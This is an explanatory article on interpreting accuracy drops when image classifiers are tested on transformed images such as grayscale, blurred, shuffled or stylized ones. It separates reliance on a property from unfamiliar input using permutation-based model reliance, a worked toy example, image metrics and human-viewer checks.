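# Testing whether an image classifier uses a property: separating reliance from unfamiliar input when accuracy drops on transformed images

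## What an accuracy drop on transformed images can mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers usually make one by training a neural network on a large collection of labeled pictures. The classifier's training distribution is the kind of picture in that collection, with its typical colors, lighting and backgrounds. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. It does not measure how the network arrives at its answers. A network that labels strawberries correctly may depend on their red color, their outline, their seed pattern, or some mixture.

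To test whether a classifier uses a property, researchers often remove that property (the target property) from the test pictures and measure how far accuracy falls. They remove it with a transformation, a fixed operation applied to every test picture. Grayscale conversion discards color and keeps brightness. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbors, which removes fine detail. A bilateral filter also smooths, but mostly among pixels of similar color, so strong edges survive. Patch shuffle cuts the picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them, which disrupts shape. Silhouetting fills the object with solid black. Edge extraction keeps only thin lines where the brightness changes sharply. Stylization keeps the picture's layout but gives it the surface appearance of another picture, often a painting.

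A large drop in accuracy on transformed images can mean that the model used the property the transformation removed, and this is how such drops are usually interpreted. But a model that never used the property can show the same drop, and an experimenter can't tell from accuracy alone which case applies.

### The silhouette and edge tests

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues ran into the difficulty in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019). They asked whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognize objects by shape, as people mostly do, or by texture. CNNs, then the dominant kind of image classifier, classify a picture using filters that scan small regions of it. The networks in the study had already been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

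The researchers gathered 160 color photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks labeled correctly, which guaranteed near-perfect accuracy on the originals. They made a grayscale version, a black silhouette and an edge drawing of each photograph. Human volunteers saw the same pictures for a fraction of a second and chose among the same 16 categories.

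Converting images to grayscale made no difference to people or networks. The networks did far worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on edge drawings. Reliance on texture could explain these gaps, but Geirhos and colleagues identified a confound. CNNs tend to cope badly with domain shift, a large change in image statistics between the photographs used in training and unfamiliar kinds of drawings. For their main experiment, they used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another and still look more or less natural. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes that choice as a practical workaround for the domain shift caused by purer stimuli such as sketches.

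A silhouette lacks texture, but it also lacks color, shading and every contour inside the outline. Geirhos and colleagues count those inner contours as part of an object's shape, so by their definition the silhouettes had lost some shape too. Edge drawings keep many of the inner contours, but the networks fell further behind people on them than on silhouettes. If missing texture alone explained the gap, one would expect it to be similar for both nearly textureless versions, or smaller for the edge drawings. The pattern fits unfamiliarity better, since a sheet of thin black lines looks very different from a photograph, but the experiment doesn't prove that unfamiliarity was the cause.

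These results are now history as far as the networks' abilities go. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, reused the silhouettes and edge drawings among 17 tests of performance outside the training distribution. Across 52 models, the biggest improvement came simply from more training data, between 14 million and 940 million pictures in place of about one million, and the best models beat people on most of the tests. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave silhouettes from the original study to 45 current models, and 34 of them answered more accurately than the human observers. (Fifteen of the 45 had some help: they do not produce labels by themselves, so the researchers fitted a simple readout on separate examples.)

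The silhouettes have not changed since 2018, so the difference must come from the models. Perhaps newer models depend less on texture, or perhaps training on several hundred million pictures makes black shapes on a white background less unfamiliar. Familiarity with a particular distortion is probably not the full explanation, since in *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic distortions, the best vision models match or beat people even on distortions that were probably absent from their training data. A small drop therefore needs interpreting as much as a large one.

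### Three causes of a drop

Accuracy can drop because the transformation removed a property that the model used, which is the cause experimenters hope to detect. A network that tells ripe from unripe tomatoes by redness will fail on grayscale pictures, and that failure is evidence that it relies on color.

A transformation can also destroy other useful information. Isolation, the degree to which a transformation removes the target property and leaves everything else unchanged, is never perfect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured it for several common operations on 800 ImageNet pictures. At one typical setting, Gaussian blur reduced the texture score to 0.35 of its original value, as intended, but also reduced the shape score to 0.66 of its original value. A network that relied only on outlines would therefore lose accuracy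 under blur, and a careless reader would attribute the loss to reliance on texture. The main objection to such tests in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is that the accuracy drop combines the effect of the model's reliance with that of the amount of category information the transformation destroyed.

The remaining cause is unfamiliarity, or distribution shift. The transformed pictures differ from anything in training, and the network performs worse because of the difference itself. This kind of loss reflects fragility, and it can occur whether or not the model used the target property. It can also be large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet picture's pixels with a constant value. The accuracy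 of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks of the same design reached 63.53% when trained on such pictures.

So most of the information needed for the task was still in the images. This doesn't quite prove that unfamiliar input caused the drop in accuracy. The original network may have depended on the fine detail that was removed, while the retrained ones learned to use what remained. Hooker and colleagues write only that a large drop without retraining might come from the shift in distribution.

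The same uncertainty applies to more recent results. Burgert and colleagues cut pictures into a six-by-six grid, shuffled the squares, and measured retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the transformed pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. A ResNet-50 trained with a basic recipe retained 28%, one trained with a modern recipe retained 62%, and human volunteers retained 76%. The researchers interpret the 28% as heavy reliance on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts, and the 62% as a sign that better training reduces this reliance.

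The two networks share an architecture but were trained differently. Modern training recipes include augmentation, which alters training pictures at random, for instance by blanking out squares. If a network was trained on pictures with square holes, a shuffled picture may resemble its training pictures more closely. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They note that the block-like structures that shuffling creates can affect a model independently of shape, and that results for pretrained models may reflect a resemblance between the transformation and the augmentation. Their figures of 28% and 62% are sound measurements of accuracy on shuffled pictures, but it is unknown how much of the difference comes from reliance on shape.

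### Three claims that one drop can seem to support

People who report these tests easily switch between claims that need different evidence. "This model uses color" is about one trained network. "The task can be solved without color" is about the images and their labels, so its truth doesn't depend on that network. "The model uses color more than shape" compares two effects, so it requires a common measure for both.

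Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five collections of medical images, with only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation. Converting the images to grayscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the collections. The researchers infer that the networks depend strongly on color, which is plausible because color often matters for diagnosis in skin lesions and stained tissue. But a network trained only on color slides has never seen a gray one, so the drop could also come from unfamiliar input. A hospital that only wants to know whether the network will work on grayscale scans can use the result without knowing the cause. The result is much less useful for predicting whether a slight change in stain will alter the diagnosis, because a slightly different stain departs far less from the training images than removing all color does.

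The statement about the task can be true while the statement about the model is false, and vice versa. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) give a strict criterion for importance to the task, that a variable should get zero importance exactly when it is independent of the outcome once all the other variables are known. An important variable must therefore supply information that the others do not. They illustrate overlap with house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. A price model might rely heavily on the number of rooms even though that variable is barely needed for the task, since another model could do almost as well from floor area.

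Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, make the same distinction in terms of models. A common procedure fits one model with a variable and another without it, then compares their errors. They call what this measures "algorithm reliance", because the result depends on two models and does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. Retraining a classifier on transformed images is a procedure of this type. Fisher et al. also stress that many models can fit the same data almost equally well while depending on entirely different variables. A finding about one ResNet-50 therefore may not hold for another with the same accuracy, let alone for CNNs in general.

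Accuracy drops are hardest to interpret when they are used to compare properties. Burgert and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely mainly on local shape, because shuffling small patches reduced their accuracy more than smoothing away texture. Jiang and colleagues compared texture and shape transformations at strengths estimated to do similar damage to the differences between categories, and all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy when texture was removed. They also replaced patch shuffling with a smooth warping of the picture, so the reversal can't be attributed to the matching alone. The ranking of two properties evidently depends on which transformations an experimenter picks and how strong they are. Jiang and colleagues also distinguish reliance from preference, meaning which cue a network follows when two cues point to different labels. A network could prefer texture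 in a conflict and still need shape to classify ordinary pictures.

### Reliance of a fixed model

Reliance, in the sense that matters here, belongs to a given trained model: its answers on ordinary images would change if only the target property changed. Fisher and colleagues supply a formal measure that comes close to this. Split each example into the target property X₁ and everything else X₂, and let Y be the true label. For a fixed model f and a loss function L, which assigns a penalty to each wrong answer, the ordinary expected loss is

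e_orig(f) = E[ L(f, (Y, X₁, X₂)) ].

Now draw two examples, a and b, independently. Give b the target property of a, and leave b's label and everything else about it alone. The expected loss becomes

e_switch(f) = E[ L(f, (Y⁽ᵇ⁾, X₁⁽ᵃ⁾, X₂⁽ᵇ⁾)) ].

Model reliance is the ratio of the two:

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f).

A value of 1 means that scrambling the property leaves the model's loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that the loss doubles. The difference e_switch(f) − e_orig(f) works equally well and is easier to interpret for classifiers, because it equals the drop in accuracy when a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. Fisher and colleagues estimate e_switch from n examples by averaging the loss over all n(n − 1) ways of pairing one example's X₁ with another example's label and X₂.

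The swapped-in property always comes from a real example, so swapping colors, for instance, preserves the overall mix of colors in the test set, whereas grayscale conversion gives every picture the same colorless look. The measure also counts errors, while the plain-language definition counts changed answers, so the two can give different results. Suppose color is unrelated to the label, but a bad model follows it anyway. Swapping colors would change about half of that model's answers but leave its accuracy at chance, so its MR would be 1. Fisher and colleagues mention related work that tracks the changed predictions directly. The two approaches usually agree for models that are accurate because of the property being tested.

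Swapping has its own weakness, which is that it separates properties that tend to occur together in real data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) illustrates this with a medical model that takes both sex and pregnancy status as inputs. If we shuffle pregnancy status among the patients, the test evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate, and its output depends on whatever behavior the fitting procedure happened to produce for such inputs.

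Hooker and Mentch show the mechanism in a small simulation. The outcome equals x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect on it. Both variables lie between 0 and 1 and are strongly correlated (0.9), so the training points form a band along the diagonal of a square. They fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to 200 such points. Within the band, its predictions followed x₁ fairly closely. In the empty corners, where one variable is high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from training points at one end of the band or the other, and the forest's output came to depend on x₂ too. Shuffling x₂ spreads the test points over the whole square, including the corners, so the error rises and x₂ looks important even though it is irrelevant to the outcome.

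The same problem occurred with neural networks in a larger simulation with ten variables. When two variables were strongly correlated, shuffling made that pair look more important than three others with the same true weight. Linear models were unaffected, because a straight line fitted in one region determines the predictions everywhere else. Image classifiers are very flexible models, so they don't have this constraint.

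The random forest depends on x₂ in a sense, because a large enough change in x₂ changes the prediction, but this happens only at inputs that never occur. That is why the plain-language definition of reliance starts from ordinary images. For the same reason, a test can separate reliance from the effect of unfamiliar input only if the altered images are also similar to those the model was trained on.

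Newer importance measures still have this problem. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) finds it in many popular measures. One is a refinement by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici that shuffles only the part of a variable that the other variables cannot predict, but still places some points outside the data. The remedies Borgonovo and colleagues propose rescale columns of numbers before shuffling them. These do not transfer directly to photographs, which have no column for color or shape. Most image transformations are also cruder than shuffling a column, which puts individually normal values into rare or impossible combinations. Silhouetting and patch shuffle produce large black areas and straight seams that may not appear in the training pictures at all.

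### Two models with the same drop

An invented example, simple enough to work out by hand, shows what each kind of test can reveal. The task has two equally common labels, positive and negative. Every image has a color that agrees with the label 95% of the time and a shape that agrees with it 90% of the time. Color and shape are independent given the label. Every image also has a third quantity, n, which is always 0 in training. Grayscale conversion erases color and sets n to 1. In a real grayscale picture, n could represent the fact that the red, green and blue channels are identical.

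Model A follows color. Model B follows shape, except that it answers "positive" whenever n is 1. Training could not have removed this exception, because a version of B without it gives the same answer on every training image. No amount of ordinary data can therefore be used to tell the two versions apart.

On ordinary images, A is right 95% of the time and B 90%. Converting the images to grayscale removes the color that A uses. Its answers, whether constant or random, are then unrelated to the label, so with balanced labels it is right half the time. On grayscale images n = 1, so B answers "positive" to everything and is also right half the time. A therefore retains 53% of its original accuracy and B retains 56%. Correcting for chance, by subtracting 50 points from each accuracy before dividing, gives exactly zero for both. Anyone who took the drop as a measure of reliance would wrongly conclude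 that B, like A, depends completely on color.

Retraining does not help to tell them apart. When a new model is trained and tested on grayscale images, n is 1 everywhere, so it is no longer unusual, and shape is the only useful cue left. The retrained model reaches 90% with either design, because that is the best accuracy possible on this task without color. With both cues available, the best possible accuracy is 95%, achieved by always following color, since the odds favor color by 19 to 9 when the cues disagree. Losing color therefore lowers the best possible accuracy by five points, but it lowers model A's accuracy by 45. All of A's loss came from the missing color, so it would be a mistake to take the recovery from 50% to 90% as evidence that fragility caused the original drop.

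The next test sets n to 1 and keeps the color. It is a control transformation, which reproduces what is unfamiliar about the altered images without changing the target property. A's accuracy stays at 95%. B's drops to 50%, the same as under grayscale, so n alone is enough to cause B's entire loss.

Finally, we can reverse the color of every image and change nothing else. A's accuracy drops to 5%, because A is now right only on images whose original color disagreed with the label. B's accuracy stays at 90%. Neither model has to extrapolate, because the training images already include every combination of color and shape. Color and shape disagree in 14% of the training images, though they now disagree in most images.

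| Test | Color | n | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | intact | 0 | 95% | 90% |
| Grayscale | erased | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Grayscale, after retraining | erased | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| n changed alone | intact | 1 | 95% | 50% |
| Color reversed alone | reversed | 0 | 5% | 90% |

Neither the grayscale drop nor the retrained accuracy distinguishes the two models. Changing n alone does, and so does reversing color, but only the reversal shows directly which model uses color. A third model could follow color and also share B's quirk about n. Its accuracy would fall to 50% when only n changes, as B's does, and to 5% when color is reversed, as A's does. A control transformation can therefore show that a model is fragile, but a fragile model may also rely on the property.

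The formal measure agrees with the reversal. Swapping colors between randomly chosen images raises A's error rate from 5% to 50%, which gives a model reliance of 10 and a difference of 45 points. B's error rate stays at 10%, which gives a model reliance of 1 and a difference of zero. The accuracy drop on grayscale images happened to match the difference for A, but for B it was 40 points, even though B does not rely on color.

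Grayscale conversion can also accidentally damage information other than color. A red object and its green background can have the same brightness, for example, so the conversion can hide the object's outline. Suppose that, as a result, shape now agrees with the label only 80% of the time. A model that follows shape and has no quirk would fall from 90% to 80% accuracy without ever using color as a cue. A retrained model would also reach 80%.

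Reversing shape alone leaves A at 95% and lowers B to 10%, so A uses color rather than shape and B does the opposite. Comparing the two properties is fair here because each has only two values and a reversal means the same thing for both. Color and shape in real photographs can't be reversed this way, and nobody who tests a real network has a list of the quantities that correspond to n.

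## Choosing a transformation and checking what it removes

No transformation isolates its target perfectly, so an experimenter needs to know what else each one removes and what it adds, such as seams, halos or unnatural smoothness. They can then pick a transformation whose side effects matter little for the claim, and look for those effects in the results.

### Removing color

Grayscale conversion usually computes brightness as a weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values. A common formula is

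Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B.

Software then copies Y into all three channels because the network takes three-channel input. This conversion removes color, but it also removes any edge between two colors with the same Y. For example, a pure red berry (255, 0, 0) and a green leaf (0, 130, 0) both have a Y of 76, so the berry's outline against the leaf disappears.

It is unclear how often this happens in natural scenes. *How redundant are luminance and chrominance information in natural scenes?* describes the literature as contradictory. Some studies found that brightness differences mark most edges and color adds little, while another found that brightness edges and color edges are relatively independent. Grayscale also makes the surviving edges harder to interpret. In *Color improves edge classification in human vision*, Breuil, Jennings and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge whether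 edges from natural scenes were changes of lighting, such as shadows, or changes of material. According to *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues*, people did better with color patches than with gray ones, and a computer classifier that used color beat one that used only brightness. So a network might lose accuracy in grayscale because it used color to find the object's shape.

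The choice of grayscale formula also matters. Kanan and Cottrell (2012), in *Color-to-Grayscale*, compared thirteen conversions using the hand-designed image descriptors of the time and found that recognition performance depended on the conversion. The one that generally worked best for faces and objects was not one of the two that worked well for textures. Those descriptors are no longer in common use, but *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, which converted tissue slides for deep networks, found visible differences in brightness and contrast among the conversions it tried. Some conversions are designed to give equally bright colors different grays. The survey *Two Decades of Colorization and Decolorization for Images and Videos* (2022) covers several of these and warns that the ones that adjust contrast locally can create halos in areas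 of constant color.

A programming mistake can also distort the conversion. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, points out that the widely used OpenCV library loads images with the channels in the order blue, green, red, while most other Python tools expect red first. Applying the formula above to channels in the wrong order swaps the weights for red and blue. The result still looks like a normal gray image, but reds are too dark and blues too bright.

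Channel shuffle, the other color transformation in the study by Burgert and colleagues, swaps the three color channels at random, so a red flower may turn blue. The plain average of the channels stays the same at every pixel, but the weighted brightness Y changes. Most color edges survive, but objects appear in colors they never have in reality.

Neither operation removes what a network has learned about color. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested five vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Simple classifiers fitted to those numbers could predict an object's usual color from a gray picture more often than always guessing the most common color, which was right 13.98% of the time. A network that has recognized a banana can presumably infer that it is usually yellow. A grayscale test can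 therefore check whether a network needs the color in the picture, but not whether its internal features represent color.

### Removing texture and fine detail

A picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad waves that cross the frame once or twice to ripples a few pixels wide. Frequency filtering keeps some of these waves and discards the rest. A low-pass filter keeps the broad ones. Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter with a gradual cutoff. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) also treat shrinking a picture and enlarging it again as low-pass filtering. An abrupt cutoff separates the frequencies more exactly but leaves faint ripples beside strong edges. A high-pass filter keeps grain and thin edges but discards gradual shading, and the result looks much less like a photograph than a blurred picture does.

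Spatial frequency is a poor stand-in for texture. Blur weakens the fine detail in fur, but it also weakens whiskers, bicycle spokes and the sharp part of every outline. Wolff and colleagues found that a blur of 2.5 pixels lowered a large model's accuracy on distorted pictures by 6 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the loss of features that the model could use, which need not be textures.

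The bilateral filter tries to spare the outlines. *Embedding Bilateral Filter in Least Squares for Efficient Edge-preserving Image Smoothing* (2018) gives the formula for the new value u of pixel s as a weighted average over its neighbors t:

u(s) = (1/Z) Σₜ G₁(‖s − t‖) · G₂(‖g(s) − g(t)‖) · g(t).

Here g is the original picture and Z makes the weights add up to 1. G₁ and G₂ are bell curves that assign a difference d the weight exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is the curve's width. G₁ gives less weight to distant pixels, as in Gaussian blur, and G₂ gives less weight to pixels of a different color.

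Burgert and colleagues set the color width to 170, which is wide for channels that run from 0 to 255. If color difference means straight-line distance between RGB values, black and white are 442 apart, so a white pixel gets only about 3% of the full weight when the filter averages around a black neighbor. But if each channel differs by 50 levels, the distance is 87 and the weight is still 88%. The filter therefore preserves strong edges but blurs weak ones almost as much as plain averaging would, so a white bear on snow could lose much of its outline.

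The bilateral filter also makes some edges sharper than they were, an artifact called the staircase effect. *Quantitative Evaluation of Base and Detail Decomposition Filters Based on their Artifacts* (2018) ranks it among the worst of the measured filters for this artifact. The filter can also alter colors. *Improved Edge Awareness in Discontinuity Preserving Smoothing* (2011) describes colors bleeding across boundaries, new colors appearing, and bright opposing colors of similar intensity merging into muted browns and grays. An experimenter who uses a bilateral filter to test for texture may therefore also remove some color.

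Stylization replaces texture instead of smoothing it. Geirhos and colleagues stylized all of ImageNet, giving each photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They used AdaIN, which runs both pictures through a network, adjusts the average and spread of the photograph's internal features to match the painting's, and turns the result back into a picture. The global shape tends to survive, but local texture no longer predicts the label, which a later test with networks restricted to small image regions confirmed.

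Replacing a photograph's texture with a painting's can introduce other changes. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that stylization adds too much high-frequency detail, because a network trained on stylized images handled blur worse than one trained on ordinary images. Standard style transfer also copies the painting's colors, so a drop in accuracy could come from wrong colors. *Preserving Color in Neural Artistic Style Transfer* (2016) describes two ways to avoid this: shifting the painting's colors to match the photograph's before the transfer, or transferring style only in the brightness channel and keeping the photograph's own color. Comparing accuracy under standard stylization with accuracy under either method gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop is due to color. When the style image is a photograph of an object, as in cue-conflict images, parts of that object's shape can also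 appear in the result.

### Disrupting shape

Patch shuffle cuts the image into squares and rearranges them, keeping every pixel value. It destroys the arrangement of parts and every contour longer than a square. As Jiang and colleagues note, it also puts pieces of the object next to pieces of background, so each part loses its usual surroundings. The shuffle adds straight seams where the squares meet. A six-by-six grid on a picture 224 pixels wide has squares about 37 pixels wide and five seams in each direction.

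*Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022) describes grid shuffling as altering only the global structure of an image, which is fair when the squares are large. Small squares cut through the parts of an object, so Burgert and colleagues use a three-by-three grid to suppress global shape and a six-by-six grid to suppress local shape. The 2022 paper also includes a useful counterpart that scrambles the pixels inside each square but leaves the squares in place, which keeps the rough layout and destroys local detail.

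To find out how much the seams matter, Burgert and colleagues copied them, two pixels wide, from the shuffled pictures onto the unshuffled originals. With an eight-by-eight grid, their basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 on pictures with pasted seams and 0.07 on fully shuffled ones. The seams explain only part of the damage, but it is a substantial part. (The pasted lines also interrupt contours slightly, so even this control is not perfectly clean.)

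Vision transformers need extra care because they begin by dividing the picture into small fixed patches, often 16 pixels wide. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested how well the contents of a colored grid could be recovered from such encoders. Accuracy depended on both the number of cells and how they lined up with the encoder's patches, and cells split across patch boundaries were harder to recover. The study did not test shuffled photographs, but the same could easily apply to them. On a 224-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches, a seven-by-seven shuffle puts every seam on a patch boundary, whereas a six-by-six shuffle puts four of the five seams in each direction inside patches. The same shuffled picture may therefore disrupt two transformers with different patch sizes by different amounts.

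Patch rotation rotates each square patch in place. Like shuffling, it breaks contours at the patch borders, but it keeps the patches in position, so a head stays above a body. It also changes the direction of textures, since a quarter turn makes vertical stripes horizontal.

Grid distortion, which Jiang and colleagues chose instead of shuffling, leaves no seams. It lays a control grid over the picture, moves the grid points by random amounts, and smoothly stretches the picture to follow them. The density of the grid and the largest permitted movement set the distortion's strength. Contours bend and proportions change, but neighboring parts mostly stay next to each other. However, textures stretch too, so some fine detail changes along with the shape.

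### Four image metrics

Burgert and colleagues measured these effects by comparing each original picture x with its transformed version x̂. They used two texture metrics and two shape metrics, all defined on grayscale pictures.

Local variance (LV) measures contrast at small scale. Divide the picture into windows of 11 by 11 pixels, compute the variance of brightness within each, and average over the windows to get V. Then

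LV = min(1, V(x̂) / V(x)).

High-frequency energy (HFE) uses the wave patterns described above. Let H be the share of the picture's total energy in waves beyond a chosen frequency, here a radius of 11 from the center of the frequency plot. For a 224-pixel picture, that means waves shorter than about 20 pixels. Then

HFE = min(1, H(x̂) / H(x)).

Edge similarity (ESSIM) starts from an edge map S, which records how steeply brightness changes at each pixel:

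S(x) = √( (∂x/∂horizontal)² + (∂x/∂vertical)² ).

It compares the two edge maps with SSIM, a standard index of how well two pictures match in local brightness, contrast and pattern:

ESSIM = SSIM( S(x), S(x̂) ).

Gradient correlation (GC) keeps the two directions separate. With gₕ for the horizontal changes in brightness and gᵥ for the vertical ones,

GC = ½ [ corr(gₕ(x), gₕ(x̂)) + corr(gᵥ(x), gᵥ(x̂)) ].

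The texture score is the average of LV and HFE, and the shape score is the average of ESSIM and GC. An untouched picture scores 1 on everything. (Burgert and colleagues call the average harmonic in their main text, but their published scores match the ordinary arithmetic mean given in their appendix.) A good texture-removing operation has a low texture score and a high shape score, and a good shape-removing operation has the reverse. These are the results for 800 ImageNet pictures:

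| Transformation | LV | HFE | Texture score | ESSIM | GC | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.521 | 0.737 | 0.855 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur (σ = 2) | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.349 | 0.744 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| Median filter | 0.399 | 0.316 | 0.357 | 0.584 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Box blur | 0.237 | 0.148 | 0.193 | 0.436 | 0.289 | 0.363 |
| Non-local means | 0.723 | 0.690 | 0.706 | 0.730 | 0.864 | 0.797 |
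| Patch shuffle (6 × 6) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 | 0.176 |
| Patch rotation (6 × 6) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 | 0.293 |

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, and a box blur replaces it with the average. Non-local means averages pixels whose surroundings look alike. At these settings, there is little reason to choose the median filter or non-local means. The median filter leaves about as much texture as Gaussian blur and much less shape, and non-local means preserves shape no better than the bilateral filter while leaving far more texture. Choosing between the bilateral filter and Gaussian blur involves a trade-off. The bilateral filter leaves half of the texture score, so a network that keeps its accuracy on the filtered images may still be using texture.

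Jiang and colleagues applied the same metrics. Their values for the same Gaussian blur (0.389, 0.303, 0.787 and 0.567) are close to the ones above, which suggests that the measurements carry over between the two sets of pictures. Grid distortion scored 0.811 and 0.817 on the texture metrics, 0.223 on edge similarity and 0.015 on gradient correlation. By these numbers, it disrupts shape even more than patch shuffle does, but it also removes some texture.

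The perfect texture scores for shuffling and rotation may be misleading. Both texture metrics are capped at 1, so they can't show added detail. If shuffling left texture alone, small random changes should push some pictures slightly below 1 and lower the average. An average of 1.000 suggests that nearly every picture reached the cap, probably because the seams added contrast and high frequencies. Computing the ratios without the cap would show what a transformation adds.

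The texture metrics also respond to changes other than texture loss. A sharp outline crossing an otherwise plain window produces high variance, so softening outlines lowers LV even where there was no texture to remove. Darkening an image by halving every pixel value cuts variance to a quarter, so LV drops to 0.25, while HFE stays at 1 because the share of energy at each frequency doesn't change. The texture score is then about 0.63, although every pattern in the picture is still there.

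Because the metrics use only brightness, they can't detect the color changes that a bilateral filter or channel shuffle may cause. They are also no use for checking grayscale conversion. Jiang and colleagues report values between 0.994 and 0.996 for it, as one would expect when comparing two gray versions of the same picture. The score would not drop even if a berry vanished into its leaf in the gray version. To catch such losses, one can use the edge metrics to compare each color channel of the original with the gray image.

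### A shift of five pixels

Jiang and colleagues found a simple case in which the shape metrics fail. When they moved a picture five pixels to the side, both metrics fell sharply, although the object's shape had not changed.

ESSIM and GC are sensitive to small shifts because they compare the two pictures position by position, and an edge is only a few pixels wide. In a row of 21 pixels that is dark on the left and light on the right, the differences between neighbors form a list of 20 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 at the edge. This list has a correlation of 1 with itself. After a shift of five pixels, the 1 lines up with a 0, and the correlation falls to −1/19, or about −0.05, as low as for two unrelated pictures. The texture metrics barely change, because variance and frequency content do not depend on where things are in the picture.

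A low shape score can mean that the edges have moved rather than that the shape is gone. This matters for patch shuffle, patch rotation and grid distortion, which all move parts of the image. The gradient correlation of 0.015 under grid distortion shows that almost no edge is still in its old position, but it doesn't measure how much a cat still looks like a cat. The shape metrics are easier to trust for blurs and similar filters, which leave edges roughly where they were.

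The opposite failure is also possible, where the score stays high even though the transformation has removed what distinguishes one category from another. Erasing the crossbar of a printed G nearly turns it into a C, but almost all of the edges remain, so the score barely drops. Many ImageNet categories are dog breeds or bird species that differ in details this small. Pixel metrics weigh every part of the image equally, whether or not it matters for the label. Jiang and colleagues addressed this with an index of how well the categories can still be separated after a transformation, which is mainly useful for matching the strengths of different transformations.

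### Checking with human viewers

A more direct way to check whether a transformation has made an object's category unrecognizable is to ask people to name the object. Burgert and colleagues did this with 20 volunteers and 800 pictures, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. Each picture had five versions, and each volunteer saw only one version of it, so nobody could recognize a transformed picture from having seen the original. The picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. The volunteers then picked one of the 16 category names or a button marked "not clear".

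They named 96.9% of the original pictures correctly. Their retained accuracy was 0.999 in grayscale, 0.979 after bilateral filtering, 0.965 after a three-by-three shuffle and 0.763 after a six-by-six shuffle.

These successes show that after a six-by-six shuffle, at least about three quarters of the pictures people could name before still contain enough information to pick the right category out of 16. If a network fails on those pictures, it isn't because the shuffle removed all information about the category. But human accuracy can't be used to tell whether the network fails because it relies on shape or because the shuffled pictures are unfamiliar to it.

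The limit applies only to the task people performed. Recognizing a dog in a smoothed picture does not show that the breed is still visible, so a human check should use the same labels as the model's test. The limit also depends on which pictures people saw. Burgert and colleagues mostly picked the ones that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence. These are probably clear, typical examples, so people might do worse on an average test picture.

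People may not notice when a transformation removes fine detail, because human vision has limits. Wolff and colleagues found that, on the pictures in their benchmark, human sensitivity to fine detail at a viewing time of 200 milliseconds resembles the effect of a Gaussian blur of about 2.5 pixels. If so, a blur of 2 pixels removes mostly detail that people would have missed anyway in that time. High human accuracy after smoothing then shows that the category is still recognizable from coarse information, but the smoothing may have removed fine detail that a network could use.

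People's failure to name an object is harder to interpret than their success, because the information may still be there in a form they can't use. In the 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues, for example, the best models outperformed people on most of the tests.

Experimenters can overlook leftover cues in this way. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) describe a case from their own work in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. They designed a task in which a network had to tell closed outlines from open ones among scattered line segments, and assumed that it required following the whole outline. They then tested a network that could only use regions of 33 by 33 pixels, far too small to follow the whole outline, and it scored close to 90%. The distracting lines were all at least 32 pixels long, so a short segment with a loose end was enough to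 reveal an open outline. Shuffled pictures could have a similar problem, because a single square may contain a revealing detail that no person would think to look for.

Funke and colleagues also warn that people bring a lifetime of visual experience to such comparisons. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) adds that people may have seen distorted pictures before, which gives them an unfair advantage over networks that have not. This experience is useful when checking a transformation, because the aim is to find out what the pictures still contain. Researchers use short flashes and noise masks to make human vision more comparable to a network that processes each picture in a single pass. Someone who only wants to check for lost information should instead let people look as long as they like, after some practice on other transformed pictures.

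### Using two transformations for one property

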